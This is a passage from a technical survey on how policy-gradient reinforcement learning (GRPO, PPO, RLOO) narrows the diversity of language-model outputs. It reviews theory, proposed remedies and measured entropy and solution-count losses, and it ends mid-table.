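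Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty to the objective also changes the outcome. Suppose training maximises expected reward plus τ times the policy's entropy. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the policy then converges exponentially fast to a softmax of r/τ. With τ = 0.2, A and B each end at 49.8% and C at 0.3%, wherever training started. With a KL penalty instead, A and B end in the same proportion as in the reference policy.

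A weak penalty may act too late to matter. Suppose the reference splits A and B 5 to 3, and drift has brought them to 90 to 10. With the penalty included in the advantages, A still gains on B until the probability of a wrong answer falls below about 0.4β, or 0.04% at the common β of 0.001. The log-ratio of A to B then moves back towards the reference by at most 0.0003 per unit of time, so recovery takes several thousand units. A run that stopped after a few hundred would show only the drift, even though the policy that maximises its objective gives both answers. This may partly explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on one number at several values of β.

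The larger doubt concerns the separate logits, which no language model has. Rad and colleagues handle this by assuming that each mode behaves as if it had a single logit. The result can change if each wording has its own logit instead. Suppose A's probability of 0.5 is spread evenly over ten wordings and B has only one. Each wording of A would then get a signal of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, against 0.06 for B, and B would overtake A despite starting behind. If every reply of hundreds of tokens had its own logit, the separate-logit model would predict almost no movement, because each reply is so improbable. Any drift in a real model therefore depends on how updates to one reply affect similar ones.

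Measurements on language models broadly agree with the theory, but not in every detail. *Back to Basics* (2026) tracked entropy during training and reports that GRPO kept reinforcing the answers the model was already most confident in. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that GRPO also made models more confident in their wrong replies, which does not fit well with a theory in which the probabilities of wrong answers even out. The paper attributes this to features of GRPO that the bandit model leaves out. All tokens of a reply share one advantage, so a correct answer also raises the probability of tokens that did not contribute to its success, and the clipping favours increases in probability over decreases.

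### Stalling near a mediocre answer

The factor of p(o) also delays learning that a rare output is better than a common one. Mei and colleagues prove that exact softmax gradients eventually reach the best output, with a shortfall in reward that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The constant multiplying 1/t depends on the lowest probability the best output has during training, which can be tiny.

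They illustrate this with three outputs that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The expected reward J is 0.149, so the update signals are 0.0085 for the best output, 0.0376 for the second-best and −0.0461 for the worst. The signal for the second-best output is more than four times as large as the signal for the best. Once the second-best output dominates, J is near 0.9, and the signal for the best output is an advantage of only 0.1 multiplied by a very small probability. The algorithm needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best output. When they swapped the first two starting probabilities, it was close to the optimum after 100 updates. In an example with five outputs, the policy stayed near a poor one for about 8 million updates, and an entropy bonus made convergence much faster.

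These runs also contradict part of the account by Sinha and colleagues, who write that the initial update signals determine the winner and that the process has a point of no return. Here the output with the largest initial signal eventually loses. With exact gradients, an early lead settles only ties.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. When the policy puts almost all its probability on a mediocre output, the small probability left on worse outputs pulls J below the mediocre output's reward. The mediocre output then has a positive advantage, and because its probability is near 1, its logit grows at a rate close to that full advantage. In the example, when the policy is concentrated on the second-best output, the best output's logit catches up only if the best output is at least (0.9 − 0.1)/(2 × (1.0 − 0.9)) = 4 times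 as likely as the worst. This threshold rises as the top two rewards get closer, which is one reason a reward error that lowers the reward of a mediocre output can sometimes help training.

Their remedy multiplies each output's term in the gradient by a weight that depends on its advantage times its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. Rare, bad outputs then contribute almost nothing, which removes the trap. In the limit where the weight either keeps or drops each term entirely, they prove that the escape time grows only logarithmically with the initial odds against the best output. They also construct a case with shared parameters in which the method settles on a mediocre policy. On an image-classification task with a small neural network, the method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

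Stalling also occurs outside bandits. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount c for a safe fallback, so that they would give up safely when they could not solve a task. They prove that when one kind of outcome has probability close to 1, the size of the gradient is at most proportional to the total probability of the other outcomes. If a model nearly always falls back, J is close to c. Success then has an advantage of about 1 − c, but its contribution to the gradient is small because that advantage is multiplied by a probability near zero.

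A small convolutional network was trained with GRPO and with RLOO in a maze with an easy safe square and a harder goal. RLOO is a variant of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other sampled attempts. At c = 0.4, both methods reached a 100% fallback rate within a few updates. RLOO did the same at every tested c of 0.3 or more, but at c = 0.1 the network stopped falling back entirely. Entropy bonuses did not help, although the bandit theory suggests they should. On mathematics problems with c = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B trained with RLOO ended up abstaining on every training problem. In a multi-turn game of Minesweeper at c = 0.5, a 4-billion-parameter model always took the fallback, so it never won and never hit a mine.

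Arora and colleagues instead maximise (1 − c) ln p(success) + c ln(1 − p(error)). Differentiating the logarithm divides the gradient by p, which cancels the small factor that causes the stall. On the mathematics problems, the same model succeeded 21% of the time and abstained 58% of the time. In Minesweeper it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained with no reward for falling back.

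Neither remedy prevents drift between equally good answers. With c = 0, the gradient of the logarithmic objective is the ordinary gradient divided by the probability of success, so it points in the same direction. The all-or-nothing version of Mei and Osband's weighting, applied to the three-output example, gives signals of 0.020, 0.012 and −0.032, exactly a fifth of the ordinary ones. Both methods move the policy along the path in the table and change only its speed. To change the split between A and B, an update has to treat them differently even though their rewards are equal.

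### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues' division of each reward by the output's probability, which they call inverse probability scaling (IPS), does this. It removes the factor of p(o) from the push that each output gets, and the logits move at the rate

dz(i)/dt = r(i) − p(i) R

where R is the sum of all the rewards. In the three-output example R is 2, and the signals become 0 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.4 for C. Training stops moving when p(i) = r(i)/R for every output, so each output's final probability is proportional to its reward. A and B end at 50% each.

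The paper presents IPS as maximising the expected value of r(o)/p(o). That expected value is Σ p(o) × r(o)/p(o) = R, which is the same for every policy that gives each output some probability, so maximising it doesn't favour any of them. The update exists only because the software treats the p(o) in the denominator as a fixed number when it takes the gradient. The resulting update is the exact gradient of Σ r(o) ln p(o), and raising that sum is equivalent to reducing the forward KL divergence from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. Sinha and colleagues use the same sum, up to sign and scale, to prove convergence. IPS spreads the policy out because it takes the logarithm of each output's probability separately, whereas Arora and colleagues take the logarithm of the total probability of success.

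p(o) is unknown in practice, so IPS-GRPO estimates it as the share of a sampled group that reached the same outcome, with a floor to keep the weights from becoming too large. For example, a group of eight might contain five copies of a correct answer A, one copy of another correct answer B, and two wrong answers. With a very low floor, the scaled rewards are 1.6 for each A, 8 for B and 0 for the wrong answers, and their average is 2. Each A has a below-average reward, so the update lowers the probability of A even though it is correct.

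The clearest test uses a grid in which an agent walks to an endpoint. Several separate regions of endpoints score highly, and the ideal distribution over endpoints is known. On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO and FlowRL, a method that also aims to match rewards, both put most of their probability on a single region. Their distance from the ideal distribution was 0.028, against 0.003 for IPS-GRPO. These must be averages per cell, since a policy stuck on one of four regions differs from the ideal by more than 1 in total. In four dimensions the gain was much smaller, 0.00052 against 0.00037. This may be because the probabilities are estimated by counting samples. In a large space most sampled endpoints are different, so they all get the same estimated probability and the scaling has no effect.

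A second grid had two endpoints with the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus almost always went to the first, while IPS-GRPO reached the two at comparable frequencies. The entropy bonus partly worked against an even split between endpoints, because it rewards variety among paths. Its optimum divides probability evenly over paths, which favours the first endpoint by 5 to 1.

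The results on language models come from HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems that each have many valid answers. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B with a reward of 1 for any valid answer, and measured the percentage of the valid answers that appeared among its samples.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
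| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but sensitive to settings. The 43.9% on the causal graphs is the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and floor. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO found only 17.6% of the answers, barely more than GRPO. With groups of eight, increasing the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the share found from 27.5% to 42.0%, even though a higher floor weakens the correction. Exact inverse weighting may therefore matter less than giving rare valid answers a moderate bonus.

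For drug-like molecules, Sinha and colleagues substituted their learning rule for the one in REINVENT, an established system for generating molecules. The number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task, and from 1 to 1,478 on a harder one. With a threshold of 0.85, it rose from 418 to 1,580 on the first task and from 0 to 20 on the second. These gains are harder to attribute to the scaling, because a batch of 64 molecules probably contains few exact repeats. Part of the gain may come from switching from REINVENT's update to GRPO's.

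Some methods before IPS also aimed to sample outputs in proportion to reward. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) do this by imposing balance conditions on the probability flowing through each step, and FlowRL brings similar ideas to language models. All such methods work poorly when there are many poor outputs. If one output has a reward of 1 and 1,000 others have rewards of 0.01 each, the rewards add up to 11, so the best output gets 1/11 of the probability, or about 9%, and the average reward of sampled outputs is 0.1. An entropy bonus with τ = 0.1 would give the best output 95%. Proportional sampling also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the best policy for expected return unchanged, but it cuts the best output's proportional share from 9% to 0.2%. HypoSpace uses rewards of 0 and 1, which avoid both problems because wrong answers get no probability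 however many there are.

Rad and colleagues stay within this easier case. Their method, G²RPO, keeps GRPO's advantage and adds a bonus to each correct answer, λ(1/(K y) − 1), where K is the number of correct modes in the group and y is the share of correct answers that fall in the same mode as this one. The bonuses average zero over the correct answers, and wrong answers get a separate adjustment so that accuracy improves about as fast as under GRPO. In their equations, the bonus multiplies the drift between correct modes by one minus the bonus's effective strength. The drift stops when this strength reaches 1 and reverses above 1, pushing the modes towards equal shares.

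G²RPO was tested against GRPO on competition mathematics, with 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty. A mode was defined as a cluster of replies that a text-embedding model places close together. Under GRPO, the average number of correct modes per problem fell from 2.35 to 1.97 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and from 3.36 to 1.45 for a 14-billion-parameter base model. Under G²RPO, it rose to 6.40 and 10.25 respectively. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 61.8% with G²RPO and 60.4% with GRPO for the smaller model, and 53.8% and 45.9% for the larger. Some of the new modes may differ only in wording, since G²RPO's bonus rewards any correct reply that lands in a sparse cluster, and in both models the average randomness of individual tokens rose above its level before training.

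## How sampling noise makes a policy commit

The exact gradient keeps two equally rewarded outputs equally likely if they start that way. Real training estimates that gradient from a few samples, which rarely split evenly between the two outputs. The estimate is correct on average, but each update depends on which outputs the policy happened to draw, and it changes the probabilities for the next draw.

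### A random walk between two correct answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, A and B. Both earn a reward of 1, and training uses REINFORCE with one sample per update and no baseline. Let p be the probability of A, and let θ be A's logit minus B's, which equals ln[p/(1 − p)]. If the policy draws A, θ rises by 2α(1 − p). If it draws B, θ falls by 2αp. The average change is

p × 2α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2αp = 0

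Each sample raises the probability of the action the policy drew. The updates to θ average to zero, so θ takes a random walk. With α = 1 and p starting at 0.5, drawing A once moves p to 0.73. A second A, now more likely than B, would move p to 0.82, and a B would move it down to 0.39.

The steps shrink on average as the policy nears certainty. At p = 0.99, a draw of A adds only 0.02 to θ, while a draw of B, which happens about once in a hundred updates, subtracts 1.98 and lowers p to 0.93. The variance of a step is 4α²p(1 − p), so for small α the walk takes about 25 times as long to cover a given distance in θ near p = 0.99 as near p = 0.5. With a floor of 0.1% on both probabilities, the walk would spend only about 1% of its time with both above 10%.

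The policy never settles permanently, because a random walk whose steps are bounded and average zero keeps crossing θ = 0. But the crossings become rarer, so a long run will probably stop close to one output, and which one depends on chance. Such a walk could have produced the runs in which GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on 2 although its base version favoured 1.

With a baseline of 1, every advantage is zero and the policy stays where it started. GRPO's group mean has the same effect, so GRPO would not move in this example at all. It moves once some answers are wrong. If a group of G answers contains n(A) copies of A and n(B) copies of B, one step changes the log-ratio of A to B by

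α a [n(A) − n(B)] / G

where a is the advantage that all correct answers share. In a group of eight with six correct answers, a is 0.58. If A and B are equally likely, the six correct answers split three and three only 31% of the time, and a split of four and two adds 0.14α to the log-ratio.

Once noise has broken the tie, the exact gradient widens the gap. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes this point about models that can express one label with several tokens. Averaging K independent samples divides the variance of the noise by K, but an update can still break the symmetry. Later updates then follow, on average, the exact gradient at the new, uneven policy.

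Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, ran this process on a toy problem with three correct outputs, each with its own logit. Even when the three started with equal probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever one the early samples over-represented until the policy collapsed onto it. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes the same effect in diffusion language models, which can reach one finished text by many paths. All of those paths earn the same reward, but sampled updates concentrate the policy on a few of them. The paper presents this as an explanation of what happens in practice, not a theorem that exact updates must collapse.

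Two papers borrow their mathematics from population genetics, where variants of a gene with equal fitness still replace one another by chance in a finite population. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO's policy drifts among correct answers until it settles on one or a few. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the fluctuations are proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates to compensate therefore leaves the total systematic change in the policy the same but cuts the accumulated noise by a factor of about 1.4.

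Both papers use the Wright–Fisher equation, in which the noise in p is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). This noise is strong enough to drive a probability to zero. Under the plain softmax gradient, the noise is multiplied by a further p(1 − p), about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the policy approaches a single output but never reaches it. The Wright–Fisher equation describes the natural gradient more accurately, and the natural gradient can get permanently stuck on one output.

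### How fast an update rule commits

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the committal rate, which measures how quickly a policy commits to an output that it keeps drawing. If the policy drew the same output at every step forever, the committal rate would be the largest exponent k for which the total probability of all other outputs shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^k, where t is the number of draws.

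In the two-output example, once A is likely, the plain gradient adds about 2α to e^θ with every draw of A. After t draws, B's probability is about 1/(2αt), so the committal rate is 1. The natural gradient divides each sampled reward by the output's probability, so it adds at least α to θ at every draw. B's probability shrinks exponentially, faster than any power of t, so the committal rate is infinite.

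A rate above 1 is dangerous because the policy can then draw a wrong output forever. If the probability of drawing anything else is 1/t at step t, the chance of drawing only the wrong output from step 2 to step T is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/T

which goes to zero, so something else eventually turns up. If the probability of drawing anything else is 1/t² instead, the same product never falls below one half. Mei and colleagues prove that a committal rate of at most 1 on every wrong output is necessary for reaching the best output with certainty. It isn't sufficient, since a rule that never updates the policy has a rate of 0 and learns nothing.

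Sampling therefore reverses the ranking of the algorithms. With exact gradients, the natural gradient reaches the best output exponentially fast, while the plain gradient's shortfall shrinks only as 1/t. With sampled gradients and no baseline, the plain gradient still converges to the best output, but the natural gradient has a positive probability of converging to any output, including the worst. Mei and colleagues generalise this into a trade-off for rules whose only information about which outputs are good comes from sampling. Such a rule can either converge to the best output with certainty, at a rate no better than 1/t, or converge faster and sometimes fail.

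They use the trade-off to explain why reinforcement learning results vary so much between random seeds, since PPO and its relatives descend from the natural gradient. The theory also supports the common practice of running several seeds and keeping the best. If each run independently has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that three runs all fail is only 0.8%.

Their proofs assume noiseless rewards and a single best output. Later work weakened these conditions for the plain gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves convergence to the best policy with a constant learning rate and noisy rewards, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate. However, converging to the best policy means abandoning all other outputs, even when one output is only slightly better than the rest.

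### Baselines that change where training ends

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, and textbooks present it as a way to reduce noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that it can also determine which output wins. Their simplest case has a good output that pays 1 and a bad one that pays 0. Let θ be the log-odds of the good output and p its probability. With the natural gradient and a baseline b, the update is

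- θ rises by α(1 − b)/p if the policy draws the good output
- θ rises by αb/(1 − p) if it draws the bad output

The average rise is α for any b. With b = −1, though, the second quantity is negative, so drawing the bad output makes it more likely. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the policy ended on the bad output in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs at three increasing step sizes. With any b between 0 and 1, both updates make the good output more likely and the failure disappears.

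Variance could still explain this case, because the baseline of −1 is also noisy. To rule that out, Chung and colleagues used three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and initial probabilities of 0.6%, 12% and 88%. At each step, they computed the minimum-variance baseline and shifted it up or down by 0.5, giving two baselines with equal variance. With the lower baseline, some of the fifteen runs quickly committed to the output with reward 0.7. With the higher one, every run reached the best output, though sometimes slowly.

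The minimum-variance baseline also sent some runs to the wrong output, and Chung and colleagues prove that this can happen at any step size. This baseline can lie below 0.7, the reward of the second-best output, so drawing that output raises its probability. They also construct a noisier baseline with which the policy reaches the best output with certainty. The outcome depends on how often an update points the wrong way, which variance does not measure.

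The usual baseline in practice is the policy's average reward J. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this baseline, with a suitably controlled learning rate, makes the natural gradient converge to the best output at a rate of 1/t. The improvement comes from smaller steps, since the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. As a policy concentrates on one output, J approaches that output's reward, so drawing it again changes the policy little. If rewards are noiseless, no update with this baseline lowers J.

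GRPO uses the group mean, an estimate of J, as its baseline, so repeated draws of one answer cannot by themselves make the policy commit, unlike with a natural gradient and no baseline. Under GRPO, the policy can commit only through groups that mix correct and wrong answers.

### Answers the policy never draws

A baseline controls what happens to the outputs that the policy draws. An output it doesn't draw gets no reinforcement at all, however good it is. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, call this selection bias. In their model, training draws N replies from the base policy, gives each correct one a reward of 1 and treats every other reply as worth 0. A correct reply with probability p earns its reward with probability

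1 − (1 − p)^N

With 8 samples, an answer with probability 0.3 appears at least once 94% of the time, and one with probability 0.01 about 8% of the time. Even with 64 samples, the rarer answer appears only 47% of the time. An answer that doesn't appear then loses probability, because the softmax shifts that probability to the answers that did.

A softmax policy never gives any output zero probability, so Lochab and colleagues overstate the case when they call the loss of an answer irreversible once its probability falls well below one over the group size. With groups of 8, an answer with probability 0.001 would still appear on average once in 125 groups, and its logit would then get a large update.

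A real run may never return to the same prompt 125 times, however. Gai and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 26,000 problems for 1,000 steps of 32 prompts each, so the run visited each problem about 1.2 times on average. An answer that isn't sampled on the first visit to a problem rarely gets another chance, but a method that works on many problems can be sampled on any of them. If the method has a 1% probability on each of 1,000 problems, 8 samples per problem will produce it about 80 times. Selection bias should therefore affect general methods less than answers specific to one problem, though we can't determine from the per-prompt model how much a success on one problem carries over to the next.

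### Gains in proportion to probability

Gai and colleagues add a second cause, reinforcement bias. They prove that if training has found every correct reply and reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, each correct reply gains probability in proportion to its probability under the base policy. They conclude that training sharpens the model's existing preferences.

The proposition is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because equally rewarded answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the base policy at that optimum. If the base policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01, the optimum with a small β gives them about 0.968 and 0.032. The common answer gained 30 times as much probability, but it was already 30 times as likely, so both answers became about three times as likely.

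At the exact optimum, then, selection bias can narrow the mix of correct answers, but reinforcement bias can't. If training misses the rare answer, the optimum multiplies the odds of the common answer over the rare one by e^(1/β), which is e^1000 at β = 0.001. The drift of the softmax gradient can also widen the gap between the two answers on the way to the optimum, but the proposition describes only the optimum itself.

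### A bonus for unlikely correct answers

Their remedy, differential smoothing, changes the reward according to whether the reply is correct. A correct reply y gets a bonus of −γ ln π₀(y), which is larger for replies that the base policy finds unlikely. At the optimum, each correct reply's probability is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 − γ/β)

When γ = 0, this is the ordinary mix. When γ = β, the exponent is zero and every correct reply is equally likely, which is also the target of GX-Chen and colleagues' MARA. When γ is larger than β, the rarest correct replies become the most likely.

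The working algorithm, DS-GRPO, adds the bonus to GRPO's advantages and uses the current policy's probabilities in place of the base policy's. For wrong replies it reverses the bonus's sign, adding γ′ ln π(y) with a separate coefficient γ′. Unlikely mistakes therefore get a bigger penalty than common ones, which discourages the policy from spreading over many kinds of error. Gai and colleagues tested the two parts separately on mathematics problems. The bonus for correct replies helped mainly when they drew many samples per problem, while the penalty on wrong replies helped regardless of how many they drew.

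When all answers in a group are correct, GRPO stops updating the policy, but the DS-GRPO bonus still raises rare answers relative to common ones on average. As a side effect, longer replies earn larger bonuses because they are less probable. At γ = 0.01, a correct reply of 300 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 per token would get a bonus of 0.9, which is more than the advantage of 0.58 that GRPO gives each correct answer when six of eight are correct.

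The paper's main theorem, Theorem 3.4, is that for a given limit on the distance from the base policy, differential smoothing can match or beat an ordinary entropy bonus on both correctness and diversity. The entropy bonus rewards unlikely replies whether or not they are correct. Gai and colleagues measure diversity with σ. They sum the squared probabilities of the correct replies, subtract the square of their total probability, and divide the result by that square. This equals minus the probability that two randomly drawn correct replies differ, so a smaller σ means more diversity. For example, two correct replies with equal shares give σ = −0.5, while shares of 90% and 10% give −0.18.

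The theorem, however, states that σ is at least as large for differential smoothing as for the entropy bonus. By the paper's definition, differential smoothing is therefore at most as diverse as the entropy bonus. The appendix repeats the inequality in the same direction, and its supporting lemmas prove only the claim about correctness.

Reversing the sign would make the statement match the claim but would add nothing to it. The proofs choose the same ratio γ/β for both methods, so both give each correct reply a probability proportional to the same power of π₀(y). The mix of correct replies is then identical and σ is equal, so the inequality holds in either direction. The appendix does support a narrower but still useful claim. For the same mix of correct replies and the same limit on distance, differential smoothing can put at least as much total probability on correct replies, because it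 doesn't spread probability more evenly over the wrong ones.

### What the remedies achieve

On five mathematics benchmarks and three base models, DS-GRPO beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points in single-answer accuracy and by 0.5 to 6.7 points in Pass@64. The 6.7-point gain came on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it amounts to two more problems solved. The paper mentions three random seeds for only one of the models.

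The change in Pass@k relative to the untrained base model, measured in percentage points after each kind of training, shows more of the pattern.

| Samples per problem | GRPO | DS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 16 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

When the number of samples, k, is very large, GRPO performs worse than the base model, as one would expect if it had suppressed rare correct answers, while DS-GRPO still performs better than the base model. For k between 16 and 128, DS-GRPO is no better than GRPO, although the paper claims an improvement at every k.

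Gai and colleagues also use their framework to explain why an entropy bonus helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The bonus spreads probability over wrong replies as well as right ones, so the extra variety helps the model find some of the solutions when a problem has many, but mostly produces mistakes when it has few. To check this, they estimated the number of solutions per problem on four tasks and measured how an entropy bonus changed Pass@8. Two of the tasks are versions of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

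| Task | Solutions per problem | Change in Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0 points |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0 points |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0 point |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4 points |

The order fits the explanation, which also accounts for their finding that an entropy penalty helps on the MATH500 benchmark and hurts on Countdown. But there were only four tasks, and the models and training lengths differed between them. The solution counts came from asking a GPT-5 model how many approaches each of 200 problems had.

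In experiments by Lochab and colleagues, an entropy bonus did not always hurt on mathematics. Adding one to the GRPO objective for three models raised average Pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.2, 2.1 and 0.6 points, while single-answer accuracy changed by −0.1, +0.6 and −2.7 points. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the coefficient.

Their method, UCPO, keeps GRPO's total push on the correct answers in a group but moves part of it from likely answers to unlikely ones. Compared with GRPO, it raised average Pass@64 by 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 points on the three models. Single-answer accuracy fell by 2.0 points on the smallest model and barely changed on the other two.

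UCPO and DS-GRPO both reweight answers that the policy has already drawn, so neither can reinforce a correct answer on a problem where no sample contains it. A large enough weight could in principle make up for rarity, since an answer that appears in one group out of a hundred needs an update about a hundred times as large each time it appears. UCPO's weights can't do this because they add up to one in each group. DS-GRPO's bonus grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the answer is, so an answer a hundred times rarer gets an extra bonus of only 4.6γ.

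## How much diversity language models lose in reinforcement learning

Drift and sampling noise both narrow a policy, but the theory doesn't predict by how much in a real language model, where replies share parameters. Measured losses range from almost nothing to two thirds of the correct solutions a model used to find. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count as diversity and which earlier version of the model they compare with.

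### RLHF and open-ended text

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA fine-tuned only on example answers with versions trained further with PPO against a reward model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For each of 500 inputs, they drew 16 outputs from each model and scored how much the outputs varied in wording, meaning and logical content. To compare meanings, they used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

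The RLHF models' answers to the same input varied substantially less than the supervised models' did. On some measures, their answers to different inputs were also more alike, but this drop in variety was smaller. The RLHF models also did better on kinds of input they had not trained on. Their training started from the supervised models, so the variety was lost during reinforcement learning.

After training, a language model's outputs can vary more in wording but less in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares the base version of Olmo 3 with the finished "Think" version, which reasons at length before answering. On story-writing prompts, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge still chose the finished model's stories over the base model's more than 97%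 of the time.

*Forty Shades of Blue* counted 18 distinct shades in 100 replies from Qwen3-8B to the prompt "Name a shade of blue". It then trained the model with GRPO under six numbered roles, which differ only in one line of the system prompt. Each answer earned a reward for quality. If its quality was above a threshold set by the original model, it also earned a bonus for its distance in meaning from the closest of the other five answers. The trained model produced 40 shades, and its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 percentage points.

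So reinforcement learning can make a model's outputs more varied if the reward favors variety. The figure of 18 doesn't measure how much variety reinforcement learning had removed, because Qwen3-8B had already been through several kinds of fine-tuning. Some of the variety in the 40 shades also comes from the prompts, which give different samples different role numbers.

### Token entropy under RLVR

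When answers are checked automatically, researchers usually measure diversity by token entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 math problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The model's average token entropy fell from 0.366 nats to 0.118 with one update per batch of answers, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four.

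The drift towards likely outputs also occurs at the level of single tokens. Positive advantages reinforce tokens that were already likely, and negative advantages work against those tokens. Jin and colleagues tested this by training on one sign of advantage at a time. Token entropy fell to 0.015 with only positive advantages and rose to 0.884 with only negative ones.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximate rule for a small update to the choice of one token:

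ΔH ∝ −E[π(a) A(a) L(a)]

Here H is the entropy, A(a) is the advantage of token a, and L(a) is its log probability minus the average log probability. Entropy falls when likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages, which is normal for a model that already leans towards correct answers. Jin and colleagues credit Cui and colleagues (2025) with the same finding, that the tokens whose probabilities and advantages rise together cause most of the collapse. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that restrict updates on those tokens, and these kept entropy at about 0.2 in Jin and colleagues' runs.

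Clipping also affects entropy. Standard GRPO clips at a 20% change in a token's probability, up or down. When Jin and colleagues raised only the upper limit, to 28%, entropy rose to 0.54, because rare tokens with positive advantages had more room to grow. Raising only the lower limit to 28% left entropy at 0.016.

A third factor was the training data. With 616 problems instead of 17,000, entropy ended between 0.024 and 0.029 instead of 0.118. A run of the same length also repeats each problem more often when the set is smaller, so the effects of variety and repetition are hard to separate here.

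The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers among 64 samples per problem.

| Training | Token entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, upper clipping limit of 28% | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
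| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

The last two models have almost the same accuracy, though their entropy differs sixtyfold. The model with more entropy solves about six percentage points more of the problems within 64 attempts, so entropy is a weak guide to performance under repeated sampling. In a separate run, Jin and colleagues used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold entropy close to its starting value, and accuracy still reached 45.4.

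### Algorithm and numerical precision

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on tool-use tasks and competition mathematics. GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%, and RLOO by considerably less. In these runs GRPO trained on each batch of answers twice and RLOO only once, so the gap fits Jin and colleagues' result on repeated updates.

Some of the lost diversity may come from rounding. Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling. Common training software rounds the logarithms of both probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16 before computing the ratio. Exponentiating turns symmetric rounding errors into an upward bias in the ratio, so clipping limits increases in probability too early and decreases too late. This resembles the clipping change that lowered entropy in Jin and colleagues' runs.

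The bias is small on average, about 0.03% for a token with a log probability near −10 if the rounding errors are independent. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Petrenko and colleagues computed the ratios in full precision and also switched training to float16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding. DAPO, a relative of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, had collapsed on the tool-use tasks, but its entropy rose after the two changes. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show which one mattered. They suggest that some of the collapse in earlier papers was an artefact of numerical precision.

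They also found that low entropy can hinder further training. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one kind of task and then on the other. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage in both orders, while models trained with methods that preserve entropy kept learning.

### Counting correct solutions

Entropy and Pass@k only indirectly measure how many correct solutions a model still finds. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) counted the solutions directly, using Countdown puzzles because a program can list every valid solution. They followed a PPO run on Qwen2.5-3B and a public series of GRPO checkpoints that started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and drew 320 samples per problem.

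| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
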